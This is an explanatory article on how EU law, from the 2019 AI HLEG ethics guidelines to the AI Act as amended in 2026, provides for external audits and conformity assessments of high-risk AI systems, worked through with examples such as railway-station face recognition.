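# External auditing and third-party evaluation of AI systems in EU documents

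## What is an external audit of an AI system, and why does the EU want it?

In an external audit of an AI system, someone outside the company that makes the system systematically checks whether the system meets stated criteria. The auditor works from test results, training data and records of the choices the developers made. Accountants have long audited companies' books in this way, and inspectors examine lifts and medical devices before people use them. The criteria for AI are newer and far less settled.

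External auditing entered EU AI policy through the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), a 52-member advisory body that the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, set up in June 2018. In its April 2019 ethics guidelines, the group recommended that independent auditors be able to examine AI systems that affect people's fundamental rights. EU lawmakers have since written outside checks into two laws, the Digital Services Act of 2022, which covers online platforms, and the AI Act of 2024, which they amended in July 2026. Between the guidelines and the AI Act, companies, campaigners and officials argued over how far a company can check itself.

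### Evaluation, audit, conformity assessment and certification

A company might sell face-recognition software to a railway station. The software compares every face that passes the cameras with the photographs on a police watchlist and alerts an officer when it finds a match. The European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a policy paper that preceded the AI Act, calls this remote biometric identification. It distinguishes this from authentication, where software compares just two images to decide whether they show the same person, as at an automated border gate.

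An evaluation tests what the system does. Testers run the software on faces whose identity they already know and count its mistakes. Suppose 100,000 travellers pass the cameras in a day, none of them on the watchlist, and the software wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of them. Officers then receive 100 false alerts. If the error rate is 0.05 per cent for one half of the travellers and 0.15 per cent for the other half, because the developers had fewer training photographs of people who look like the second half, then 25 of the false alerts fall on the first half and 75 on the second. The European Commission cited research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that found a similar gap in some facial-analysis programs, which rarely mistook the gender of lighter-skinned men but often mistook that of darker-skinned women.

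The testers can stop once they have measured the software. They do not have to judge whether 100 false alerts a day is too many or whether a threefold gap between groups is acceptable.

An auditor also needs criteria to judge the system against. Suppose the railway company's contract requires that no group of travellers have more than twice the false match rate of any other, and that the supplier be able to show where it got its training photographs. The auditor can compare the testers' figures, 0.15 and 0.05, and report that the software fails the first criterion. The auditor has to read licences, purchase records and logs to check the second. An audit can therefore use an evaluation as evidence, but it also covers matters that running the software would not reveal.

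The word "audit" carries assumptions from accounting. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, the AI HLEG's July 2020 checklist for companies, defines an audit in its glossary as an independent examination of some required properties of a company, product or piece of software, which assures third parties that the subject is "free from material misstatement". That phrase fits a set of accounts, in which a company makes a statement and accounting rules fix what it must contain. It fits face recognition less well, since somebody first has to decide which properties the system must have. The checklist is also loose about independence, since it refers elsewhere to "internal and external auditors", and internal auditors are employed by the company they audit.

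A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements. EU product law often lets the provider (the company or body that puts the system on the market under its own name) carry out the assessment alone, under a procedure called "internal control". In other cases the provider must go to a notified body, a (usually private) organisation that a member state has designated to do third-party assessments. Where the law allows internal control, the station software could pass its conformity assessment without anyone outside the company looking at it.

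Certification is an outside body's written attestation that something meets a standard. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a catalogue entry for a technical report on the subject, lists systems, data, designs, claims, organisations and persons as possible objects of assessment. A certificate for the supplier's management procedures would show the railway company that the supplier has a process for testing its software on different groups of people, but not that the false-match rates are even across those groups. The same entry treats testing, inspection, certification and accreditation as separate activities. In accreditation, a national body attests that the assessor is fit to assess.

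Auditors also depend on what the company has kept and will let them see. Auditability is the property of a system that makes an audit possible. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) attributes it to both the system's design and the organisation around it, and counts the availability, accessibility and traceability of data and decisions as parts of it. If the station software overwrites its alerts every night, or if nobody recorded where the training photographs came from, even a very competent auditor can establish little. A system can be auditable without ever having been audited, and much of the EU's early writing on the subject concerns this weaker property.

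### Trust, trustworthiness and the case for outside checks

Trust is an attitude people have towards a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust. For example, travellers may walk calmly past cameras whose software misidentifies them, or resent software that works very well. EU documents move quickly between the two ideas, so it helps to check which one a given sentence is about.

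The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, released for comment in December 2018, called trust a prerequisite for people and societies to develop and use AI. The draft warned that citizens and consumers would hold back from AI unless it was "demonstrably worthy of trust", and that the economic and social benefits would then fail to arrive. A supplier with trustworthy software has no way of proving it to sceptical consumers who have heard the same assurances from worse suppliers. An outside auditor might provide that proof.

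The group also noted in the draft that people who trust AI may be trusting several different things, including the technology, the laws that govern it, and the businesses and public bodies behind it. For example, a traveller who is comfortable with the station cameras may be trusting the police rather than the software, and an audit of the software would not show whether the police deserve that trust.

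The Commission's case in the White Paper was partly about enforcement. The White Paper described AI systems as opaque, complex and hard to predict, and warned that authorities and affected people might be unable to verify how a system had reached a decision, and so whether anyone had broken the law. For example, a traveller whom officers stop after a false match can hardly prove discrimination from that incident alone, though someone with access to the system's error rates and training data perhaps could. The White Paper also warned that product safety authorities might lack the technical capability to inspect AI systems.

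The EU also had commercial reasons for wanting external audits. Officials named lack of trust as a main factor holding back the uptake of AI, alongside a shortage of investment and skills. Member states had also begun to act alone, so a company selling across the single market might have faced a different check in each country. Denmark had launched a prototype Data Ethics Seal and Malta a voluntary certification system for AI, while Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for five levels of regulation based on risk.

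### What the 2019 Guidelines ask for

The European AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum for people interested in AI policy, collected stakeholder contributions to the expert group's first workshop. One proposed a fairly complete audit regime, in which an independent control system would review and audit socially relevant automated decisions. Its auditors would test the decisions for compliance with anti-discrimination, competition and data protection law, and analyse their effects on individuals and society.

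The group settled on something more modest. The AI HLEG's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) list seven requirements that AI systems should meet. The last is accountability, meaning that somebody must be responsible for a system and the results of using it. The section on accountability begins with four sentences on auditability.

The group defined auditability as enabling the assessment of algorithms, data and design processes. For the station software, that covers the matching method, the training photographs and the records of how the developers chose and tested both. The group added that information about business models and intellectual property need not always be openly available. A serious audit is still possible, because a supplier can show its source code to an auditor who must keep it confidential. But the public then has to rely on what the auditor reports.

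Much later policy rests on the next claim, that evaluation by internal and external auditors, together with the availability of their reports, "can contribute to the trustworthiness of the technology". Read strictly, this is a little odd, because a report on the station software does not correct any false matches. It gives readers evidence about the software, which may change how far they trust it and give them better reason for their view. The software itself becomes more trustworthy only if the supplier acts, either by repairing the faults that the auditor finds or by building more carefully because it expects an audit. The European Commission later relied on the second mechanism when it argued that record-keeping duties could give companies an incentive to consider the rules at an early stage.

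In the last sentence, the AI HLEG says that systems used in applications that affect fundamental rights, including safety-critical ones, "should be able to be independently audited". The station software is clearly one of these systems, because it affects privacy and non-discrimination.

The passage recommends only that an audit be possible. A supplier that kept good logs, documented its training data and offered access to any qualified outsider would meet the recommendation even if no one ever audited its system. The Guidelines also don't specify who should conduct an audit, what method or standard to use, how often to repeat it, or what should follow from a bad report. Two auditors could examine the station software in good faith and reach opposite verdicts because one applied a limit on the total number of false alerts and the other a limit on the gap between groups. Both could claim to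 have done what the Guidelines describe.

The Guidelines are restrained on this point partly because they are not binding, and the group had said in its draft that they were no substitute for regulation. They were also meant for every use of AI, from song recommendations to medical treatment, and a single audit standard for all of these would have been hard to write. In the draft's summary, the group had advised developers to "strive to facilitate" auditability, particularly in critical contexts. It received more than 500 comments before the final version.

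The Guidelines also list certification among the non-technical methods for achieving trustworthy AI. Because not everyone can be expected to understand how an AI system works and what effects it has, the Guidelines suggest that organisations could attest to the public that a system is transparent, accountable and fair, using standards suited to the field and the AI technique. They add that a certificate can never replace responsibility, and that accountability frameworks, including disclaimers and means of review and redress, should accompany it. For example, if officers detain the wrong traveller because of a false match, the supplier cannot use its certificate to avoid responsibility, and the traveller still needs somewhere to complain.

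### From advice to a legal proposal

The AI HLEG's next publication, *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), was addressed to lawmakers. It appeared on 26 June 2019 and made 33 recommendations, which were non-binding, like the Guidelines. According to Inside Privacy's *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019), a law firm's summary, the group urged policymakers to consider a mandatory "Trustworthy AI assessment" for systems that could have a significant impact on human lives. This moved assessment from a possibility towards a duty, but such a duty would not in itself require an outsider to carry out the assessment.

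In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, the digital rights organisation Access Now objected that the overriding aim of the recommendations was to get as much AI into use as soon as possible, to the detriment of making sure it was truly trustworthy. Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now's European policy manager and a member of the expert group, wanted clarity on safeguards, red lines and enforcement. The objection also applies to audits, because if an audit is meant to increase uptake, a reassuring report serves that purpose whether or not the auditor was thorough.

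In its February 2020 White Paper, the Commission proposed a legal requirement for high-risk AI applications to go through an "objective, prior conformity assessment" before reaching the market. An application would generally count as high-risk if both its sector and its particular use involved significant risks. Remote biometric identification would always count, so the station software would have needed an assessment. Assessors could use testing, inspection or certification, and could check both the algorithms and the data sets used in development.

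The White Paper also proposes record-keeping that would make AI systems easier to audit. Developers would keep accurate records of the data they used to train and test the system, including how they selected it, and would document their programming and training methods. In certain justified cases, they would also keep the data sets themselves. They would have to produce all this on request, particularly for testing or inspection by the authorities, with arrangements to protect trade secrets. An auditor investigating why the station software makes three times as many false matches in one group as in another would need much the same material.

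Officials saw difficulties with checking a system in advance, and listed several:

- An assessor cannot easily verify every requirement beforehand. The duty to give users adequate information was their example.
- Some systems go on learning in use, so one assessment may not be enough and assessors might have to repeat it over the system's lifetime.
- A system that fails because of its training data needs a remedy, which might mean training it again in the EU.

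They therefore wanted national authorities to keep monitoring AI systems after sale, and third parties, such as those authorities, to be able to test those systems where appropriate. For applications below the high-risk threshold, they suggested a voluntary quality label whose requirements would bind any company that chose to apply for it.

The European Commission was tentative about who should do the assessing. Member states "could" entrust conformity assessments to notified bodies, and testing centres should make independent audits possible. The Commission was much firmer about the benefit: "Independent assessment will increase trust and ensures objectivity." Researchers can test whether independent assessment increases trust, but the Commission cited no evidence there that it does. The claim about objectivity assumes that an assessor from outside the company is objective, which depends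 partly on who chooses and pays the assessor.

Many organisations replied to the White Paper, and some wanted the tentative part made firm. The *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, argued that self-assessment cannot ensure that AI is trustworthy. It asked that an independent testing centre normally assess compliance before a system goes on sale, with further checks afterwards for software updates and for systems that keep learning. The final AI Act largely did not adopt this proposal, and it leaves a large share of high-risk systems to internal control.

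The AI HLEG ended its mandate in July 2020 with ALTAI, a self-assessment tool that turns the Guidelines into questions a company answers about its own system. The group had revised the tool after a pilot in which, by the Commission's count, over 350 organisations tested an earlier version. Under accountability, the group asks whether the company has set up mechanisms that make auditing easier, such as tracing the development process, recording the source of the training data and logging what the system does and its good and bad effects. The next question is whether independent third parties can audit the system. A later question is whether the company has planned for outside guidance or third-party auditing of its ethics and accountability measures, and whether these outsiders stay involved after development ends.

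These are better questions than the Guidelines alone would have prompted. The station's supplier would have to think about its logs, and whether an auditor could still read them two years after the sale. But the supplier writes the answers, nobody checks them, and it can answer "no" throughout without consequence. The AI HLEG invited organisations to use whichever elements suited them, and said it did not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. A diligent company also could not easily use its answers to show the public that it had been diligent. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) pointed out that there was not yet a self-certification scheme or other formal framework around the list.

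The European Commission says the group's seven requirements guided the legislation that followed. That legislation and an accompanying code of practice split the role of the 2019 outside auditor among three kinds of auditor, each subject to different rules. One examines AI systems that individual providers sell for high-risk uses, another examines the general-purpose models (such as large language models) on which others build many systems, and the third examines the largest online platforms.

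| Outside checker | Legal basis | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body | AI Act | Assesses certain high-risk AI systems against the Act's requirements before sale or use |
| Independent external evaluator | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary route to showing compliance with the AI Act | Tests the most capable general-purpose models for large-scale ("systemic") risks |
| Platform auditor | Digital Services Act | Audits very large online platforms and search engines every year for compliance with their duties under the Act |

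## Which AI systems must an outsider check?

Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk AI systems will assess their own systems. The Act calls for an outside check mainly for biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for AI in products that an outsider already has to examine, such as many medical devices. Even then, a provider can sometimes avoid the outside check by following European technical standards.

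Article 43 of the AI Act sets out which AI systems an outsider must check. The European Commission's online guide to the Act reproduces the 2024 wording on its page *Article 43*. Most of that wording still stands, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced the paragraph on products in July 2026.

### The routes in Article 43

A provider can find its route by working through four questions:

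1. Is the system high-risk? If not, the Act requires no conformity assessment.
2. Is the system a product, or part of one, under the safety laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts? If so, the provider follows the procedure in that product law.
3. If none of those laws applies, is the system biometric? Biometrics is point 1 of the eight areas in the Act's Annex III. For the areas in points 2 to 8, the provider uses internal control.
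4. If the system is biometric, has the provider fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue in their place? If so, it can choose between internal control and a notified body. If not, it must go to a notified body.

A system is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III. The annex covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must undergo third-party assessment under EU product law.

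Annex III systems that pose no significant risk are exempt. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exemption can cover a system that performs a narrow procedural task or improves work a person has already finished. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. It has to document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning. But no outsider has to agree beforehand, so a provider that wrongly decides its system qualifies could skip even internal control.

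For Annex III systems outside biometrics, the law allows only internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system. A provider of credit-scoring software may still hire an auditor, perhaps because a bank insists on it, but the audit doesn't replace that assessment.

Whether a high-risk biometric system needs an outside check depends heavily on standards that do not yet exist. The Commission asked the European standards organisations to write them in May 2023, and Jacobs and colleagues found them still pending when they finished their article in 2026. Without standards or common specifications, every provider of such a system needs a notified body. Once the standards exist, a provider that follows them in full will not need one, so outside checks of biometric systems may become rarer. A provider that applies only part of a standard still needs a notified body. If the Commission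 publishes a standard with a restriction on one part, the provider needs a notified body for that part only.

A provider can normally choose any notified body. But if the system is for the police, an immigration or asylum authority, or an EU institution, a market surveillance authority (the public body that supervises AI systems on the market) acts as the notified body. For EU institutions, this authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

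This safeguard determines who carries out a third-party assessment but does not make one compulsory, so a supplier of police face recognition that has fully applied the standards can still choose internal control. It also covers only biometrics. Software that helps officials examine asylum applications falls under the migration point of Annex III, so its supplier assesses it without a third party.

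Product manufacturers go through a single assessment, which follows the procedure in the product law and includes the AI Act's requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. This procedure also applies when a system is on both lists. For example, a medical device that recognises patients' emotions would follow the medical device procedure, although emotion recognition is also a biometric use under Annex III.

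EU law has eight basic models for product procedures, modules A to H, and Jacobs and colleagues found all eight in use when they mapped the Section A laws. Under some modules, a notified body examines the product but not the company's quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues consider this inadequate for AI. If a system keeps learning or its outputs are hard to predict, a single inspection reveals little about how it will behave next year, so an assessor also needs to know how the company would notice and handle a change.

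The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment added an assessment of the quality management system but dropped a provision that guaranteed checks of the AI itself. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some notified bodies could then approve a manufacturer's procedures without examining its AI system. The final amendment requires both the assessment and the checks of the AI.

### Three systems taken through the procedure

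A company sells software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. Annex III lists recruitment under employment, and the ranking influences who gets an interview, so the company can't rely on the exemption for minor tasks. No Section A product law covers the software, and it is not biometric. The company must therefore use internal control, which means its own staff check its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act. The company then applies the CE marking to declare that the software meets the legal requirements.

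Suppose the tool shortlists 30 per cent of applicants under 40 and 15 per cent of older applicants with similar experience. The company's staff may well find this gap, but they also decide whether it is acceptable, and no outsider has to see the figures before the first sale.

The face-recognition software at the railway station goes through a different assessment procedure. It counts as remote biometric identification under the AI Act's definition, which appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

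If the supplier sells the software to the railway company for its own security staff, and no standards exist yet, the supplier must have a notified body of its choice assess the software. If the supplier built the software on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment and delegates the work to a notified body. If the customer is the police, the market surveillance authority does the assessment. Even if the software passes, the Act bans the police from using such systems live in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people.

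Suppose the standards are published and include a method for comparing error rates between groups of people. A supplier that applies the standards in full may choose internal control, but one that leaves out this method still needs a notified body. In principle, the supplier can therefore avoid an outside check only by running the test that should reveal the threefold gap in false matches. But under internal control, the supplier also judges whether it ran the test properly.

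The medical example is software that examines brain scans for signs of a stroke. EU medical device law sorts devices by risk into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software belongs in Class III if doctors use its output for decisions that could cause death, and a missed stroke could lead to such a decision. A notified body must assess a Class III device, so the AI is high-risk, and the AI Act's requirements become part of the same assessment. The manufacturer could not avoid the notified body by following harmonised standards, because medical device law does not offer that option for Class III.

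Any of these providers needs a new conformity assessment if it later makes a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system goes on learning, changes that the provider described in its original documentation don't count as substantial modifications. The station's supplier could therefore retrain its software every month as planned without a new assessment, but it would need one if it started selling the software to detect travellers' emotions.

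### The argument over internal control

In its 2020 White Paper, the Commission argued that independent assessment would increase trust and ensure objectivity. In the Act, lawmakers nevertheless made self-assessment the general rule outside product law. The European Commission's *Recital 125* page reproduces their reasons from the preamble. They accepted that the complexity and risks of high-risk systems make third-party assessment important. But professional certifiers' experience was in product safety, and other AI systems pose different kinds of risk. Lawmakers therefore limited outside checks, "at least in an initial phase", to products and biometrics.

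An experienced lift inspector knows how to establish whether a brake will hold. But a hiring tool can discriminate even when every part of it works as designed, and the inspector may know no better than the provider how large a gap between groups is too large. A certificate from such an inspector could give employers too much confidence in the tool.

The argument assumes that internal control will work tolerably well in the meantime and that the certifiers' inexperience is temporary. The second assumption is doubtful, because certifiers gain experience by assessing systems, and the Act does not require outside assessments of hiring, education or credit software. Without that requirement, certifiers have less reason to learn to do these assessments well, and their inexperience remains a reason not to require them.

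Article 43 lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to the areas in points 2 to 8 of Annex III without waiting for a new law. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. However, there will be no record of internal control under the Act to examine until the duties start to apply in December 2027.

When the Act was still a proposal, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, called for stronger institutional safeguards around assessments that rely on internal checks. They also wanted lawmakers to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria. The two requests are related because an outsider without clear criteria for fairness has much the same difficulty assessing a system as its provider does.

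Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) urge the German government to press the Commission to use its power under Article 43 to require third-party audits before sale. In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a position paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany, they argue that self-certification contradicts basic principles of independent oversight, and does so in areas where people's rights are especially at risk. They also expect audit reports to help national authorities, which may otherwise lack the means to judge compliance.

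Their evidence includes two cases in which they say internal checks neither detected nor disclosed a harm. One is a system in Rotterdam for predicting welfare fraud, which disproportionately targeted people on low incomes. The other is applicant-screening software from the American company Workday. Berendt and colleagues present the Workday case as if a court had established that the software disadvantaged people by race, age and disability. According to the legal commentary they cite, the court granted conditional certification of an age discrimination claim, which let the claim proceed as a collective case but did not establish that it was true.

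The cases also don't fully match the proposed remedy. Berendt and colleagues credit civil society auditors and journalists with exposing harms that internal controls had missed, and they count academics, journalists and affected communities as "third parties" alongside accredited assessors. But the power in Article 43 would only let the Commission send more providers to notified bodies. A notified body that examines a system before sale does different work from a reporter who obtains a system's data after it has affected thousands of people. The cases therefore support giving outsiders access to systems in use more than they support certifying more systems before sale.

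The case for repeated audits is stronger. Berendt and colleagues point out that a system's behaviour can change after deployment through retraining, contact with users or changes in its surroundings, and they compare re-auditing with the periodic inspection of cars. In one of their examples, a credit-scoring model that predicted defaults well in a growing economy may do badly in a recession, even though its code is unchanged. The recession would not trigger a new assessment, because the Act defines a substantial modification as a change to the system itself. The provider must monitor its system after sale, but under internal control no outsider has to check how well it does so. The notified-body procedure does include continuing surveillance of the provider's quality management system, so extending that procedure would meet part of the demand for repeated audits.

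Berendt and colleagues concede that an outside audit cannot guarantee a safe system. Their case depends on outsiders finding faults that providers miss or hide, and on having enough competent assessors who stay independent of the companies that pay them. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing and certification company that could gain business from compulsory audits. Their argument still deserves consideration, but this interest is a reason to want evidence from the kind of audit they propose.

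### When product law leaves AI out of the high-risk class

The dispute over internal control concerns systems that the Act already treats as high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at the German national accreditation body, identified a problem with how the Act classifies AI in products. Such AI counts as high-risk only if product law requires a third party to assess the product. If product law lets the manufacturer assess the product alone, the AI does not count as high-risk, even if it adds a new danger to the product.

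The Act thus measures risk by whether existing law already requires an outside check. But legislators wrote most of these product laws without AI in mind, and decided which products needed outside checks by considering older dangers, such as toxic materials or faulty brakes. Recital 64 of the Act acknowledges that products containing AI might present risks that the product laws do not address. Jacobs and colleagues find it striking that the Act's classification rule nevertheless relies on those laws.

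The table shows the effect by comparing products. It follows their mapping of the product laws and assumes that each product contains an AI safety component.

| Product | Does product law require an outsider? | Is the AI high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Class III medical device, made in series | Yes | Yes |
| Class III medical device, custom-made and not implantable | No | No |
| Most Class I medical devices | No | No |
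| Category III protective equipment (most serious risks) | Yes | Yes |
| Category I protective equipment (minimal risks) | No | No |
| Toy | Only if the maker has not applied the relevant harmonised standards | Yes, as Jacobs and colleagues read the Act |

Custom-made medical devices are the worst case. A company might make software for one patient that recommends doses of a powerful drug, where a wrong dose could kill. Medical device law puts this software in Class III, its highest risk class, but exempts custom-made devices from third-party assessment by a notified body unless they are Class III implants. Because it needs no such assessment, the software is not high-risk under the AI Act, so the company also avoids the Act's high-risk requirements on training data, documentation and human oversight. Jacobs and colleagues think legislators probably did not intend this, and they call for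 an urgent correction.

The safety rules of medical device law still apply to such software. Jacobs and colleagues do not estimate how many of these devices exist or show that any has harmed a patient. Their finding comes from comparing the laws, and it holds even if the gap is small in practice. They work for a body that accredits assessors, which may incline them to value outside assessment, although they state that their views are not necessarily their employer's.

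Some product laws partly close the gap themselves. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires a third party to assess machinery that relies on self-evolving, machine-learning behaviour for a safety function. But the requirement may not cover a safety component whose behaviour stays fixed after training, and most other product laws have no comparable rule.

A toymaker can assess its product alone if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards, and otherwise needs a notified body. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that a product should be classified as if its maker had applied no standards. The AI in a toy then counts as high-risk, although the maker may still be able to assess it alone. On a strict reading of the AI Act, a maker that can avoid the notified body is not "required" to use one, so the AI in its toys would never be high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues reject this reading because Article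 43 has a rule for manufacturers of high-risk products who use standards to avoid a third party, and that rule would then apply to nobody.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The 2026 amendment fits this interpretation. In it, the European Union confirmed that manufacturers of products that contain high-risk AI keep whatever choice of procedure their product law gives them. They do not have to choose a third-party procedure merely because a product contains it.

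A manufacturer that can avoid an outside check by applying the standards for its product may do so only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For example, the maker of a ride-on toy car with AI that brakes before obstacles may have followed every toy standard, but it still needs a notified body while there are no AI standards or common specifications to apply. As with face recognition, whether the outside check remains compulsory depends on the publication of standards.

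The amendment also narrows the high-risk class for products. AI used solely for convenience, user assistance, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, AI that predicts which floor will be busiest, so that a lift can wait there, would normally fall outside the class, but AI that stops the lift doors from closing on someone would remain in it. AI is also not high-risk if its product needs a third-party assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

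The amendment does not close the gap for custom-made medical devices, because AI in a product still counts as high-risk only if product law requires a third-party assessment.

The European Union has moved machinery almost entirely out of the AI Act's assessment system by transferring the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already contained the laws on vehicles and aircraft. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, lawmakers or the Commission add AI requirements to the law for each sector. The Commission must do this for machinery, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and the requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation will still determine when a manufacturer needs an outside assessment, so its rule on self-evolving safety functions remains important.

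By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a Section A law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, and may limit the Act's overlapping requirements for the products that law covers.

The amendment also gives all these providers more time:

| High-risk systems | Original start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring, credit and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
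| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers attributed the delay to late standards and the slow establishment of national authorities. Without standards, providers would have had to interpret broad legal requirements for themselves. But the delay also means people will encounter more of these systems before anyone, inside or outside the company, has to assess them.

Some systems could permanently avoid a conformity assessment. If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit before the start date, it can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment, as long as it makes no significant change to the design. The company with the CV-ranking software could launch it in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years without completing even internal control. Providers of systems intended for public authorities, such as the face-recognition software for the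 police, would have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if they had never altered the design.

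## How does a notified body examine a high-risk AI system?

Annex VII of the AI Act, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Annex VII* page, sets out the examination. A notified body audits the company that makes the system, examines the system's documentation, and decides whether to issue a certificate. If it issues one, it audits the company again from time to time.

The station's face-recognition software would go through all of this. In this example, its supplier sells it to the railway company for use by security guards, so the supplier can choose its own notified body. The example has to be hypothetical because the Act's duties for biometric systems don't start until December 2027 and auditors have little or no experience with the procedure yet.

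### Auditing the company

The supplier's application lists all the AI systems it makes under the same quality management system and includes the technical documentation for each. It must also include documents that describe the quality management system and an explanation of how the supplier keeps it adequate over time. The supplier must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, so that it can't apply to several and choose the most favourable result.

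The auditor compares the supplier's procedures with Article 17, which requires a quality management system to cover areas including design, testing, data collection and labelling, risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. At the station's supplier, the auditor might ask who can approve a new version of the software, which test results that person must see first, and what happens when a customer reports that guards keep stopping the wrong people. If the written procedure requires a test on every group of travellers before each release, the auditor can ask for the records of the last three releases. A missing record would suggest that the staff do not follow the procedure.

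The European Union's 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked enterprises meet certain elements of Article 17 in a simplified way, under guidelines that the Commission must write. These firms and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" may also submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The required level of protection stays the same, so an auditor who finds the simplified form insufficient will have to ask for more evidence.

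The notified body gives the supplier its decision and the reasons for it. If the supplier later wants to change its quality management system, or add another AI system to those it covers, it has to tell the notified body, which decides whether the approval still holds.

Approving the provider's procedures does not show that the AI system's error rates are acceptable, so the notified body also has to examine the system's documentation.

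### Reading the technical documentation

The supplier makes a further application for the assessment of this documentation. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, which include the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the data, the measures for human oversight, and signed and dated test reports. The auditor reads the file against Articles 9 to 15, the Act's requirements for the system itself. For the station software, the work might look like this:

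| Requirement | What the auditor reads | What the auditor checks or measures | What the auditor decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The supplier's analysis of foreseeable risks and misuse | Whether it covers wrongful stops, and whether the supplier set its test thresholds before testing | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data (Article 10) | Records of where the photographs came from, who labelled them and how the supplier looked for bias | Each group's share of the photographs, labelling errors, and overlap between training and test data | Whether the data represent the station's travellers well enough |
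| Documentation (Article 11) | The complete file | Whether it describes the version that the supplier will sell | Whether it gives enough information to assess the software |
| Logging (Article 12) | The log design and sample logs | Whether the logs show each period of use, the watchlist, the image behind each match and who verified it | Whether an investigator could reconstruct a wrongful stop |
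| Transparency (Article 13) | The instructions for the railway company | Whether the error rates in them agree with the test reports | Whether the company could interpret an alert correctly |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | The design of the alert screen and the steps for confirming a match | Whether two people can check a match separately | Whether guards could realistically reject a match |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Test reports and the security analysis | False and missed matches, including in poor light and when someone tries to fool the software | Whether performance and security are appropriate for the station |

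The Act sets precise requirements for a few of these matters. Under Article 14, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the railway company acts on it. An auditor can check fairly easily whether the software supports this. But Article 15 sets no maximum rate of false matches, and Article 10 sets no minimum share of photographs for any group. If 8 per cent of the training photographs show people from a group that makes up 30 per cent of the station's travellers, the auditor has to judge whether the photographs are representative enough.

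Where relevant and necessary for the assessment, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data sets, if appropriate through a remote connection, so it does not have to rely on the supplier's description of them. Developers use training data to set the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. They use validation data to adjust the training process, and keep test data for an independent check at the end. If photographs of the same people appear in both the training and the test data, the software may do better in the test than it would on strangers at a station. The notified body can look for such overlaps when it has access to both sets.

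Data about ethnicity make this harder. The supplier may need such data to compare error rates between groups, and Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment added, allows this under strict conditions. The supplier must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period, whichever comes first, so an auditor who arrives later may be unable to repeat the comparison. Article 4a also bars "other parties" from access to the sensitive data. The amendment does not specify whether a notified body counts as one, although Annex VII gives it full access to the data sets. The auditor might avoid the problem by bringing separate test photographs of volunteers who have agreed to this use.

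### Demanding tests and opening the model

If the file leaves doubts, the notified body can require more evidence or further tests. Suppose the supplier tested 2,000 faces from each of two groups, and the system's actual false match rates are 0.05 per cent for one group and 0.15 per cent for the other. The supplier should expect about one false match in the first group and three in the second, a difference that chance alone could easily create or hide. With 200,000 faces from each group, it should expect about 100 and 300. The notified body could reasonably reject the smaller test and ask for the larger one.

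The auditor also needs to know the settings used to produce the results. Face-recognition software typically gives each pair of images a similarity score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts, but more people on the watchlist walk past unnoticed. A supplier could make its false match rate look very good by testing at a higher threshold than any customer would use. The auditor should ask for both error rates at the threshold the station will use.

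When the supplier's tests do not satisfy the notified body, the body must carry out adequate tests itself. It cannot simply note serious doubts about the supplier's results and issue the certificate. Annex VII does not specify how many tests are adequate.

To inspect the trained model and its relevant parameters, the notified body must show in a reasoned request that it needs this access to assess conformity and that it has exhausted all other reasonable means without success. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply.

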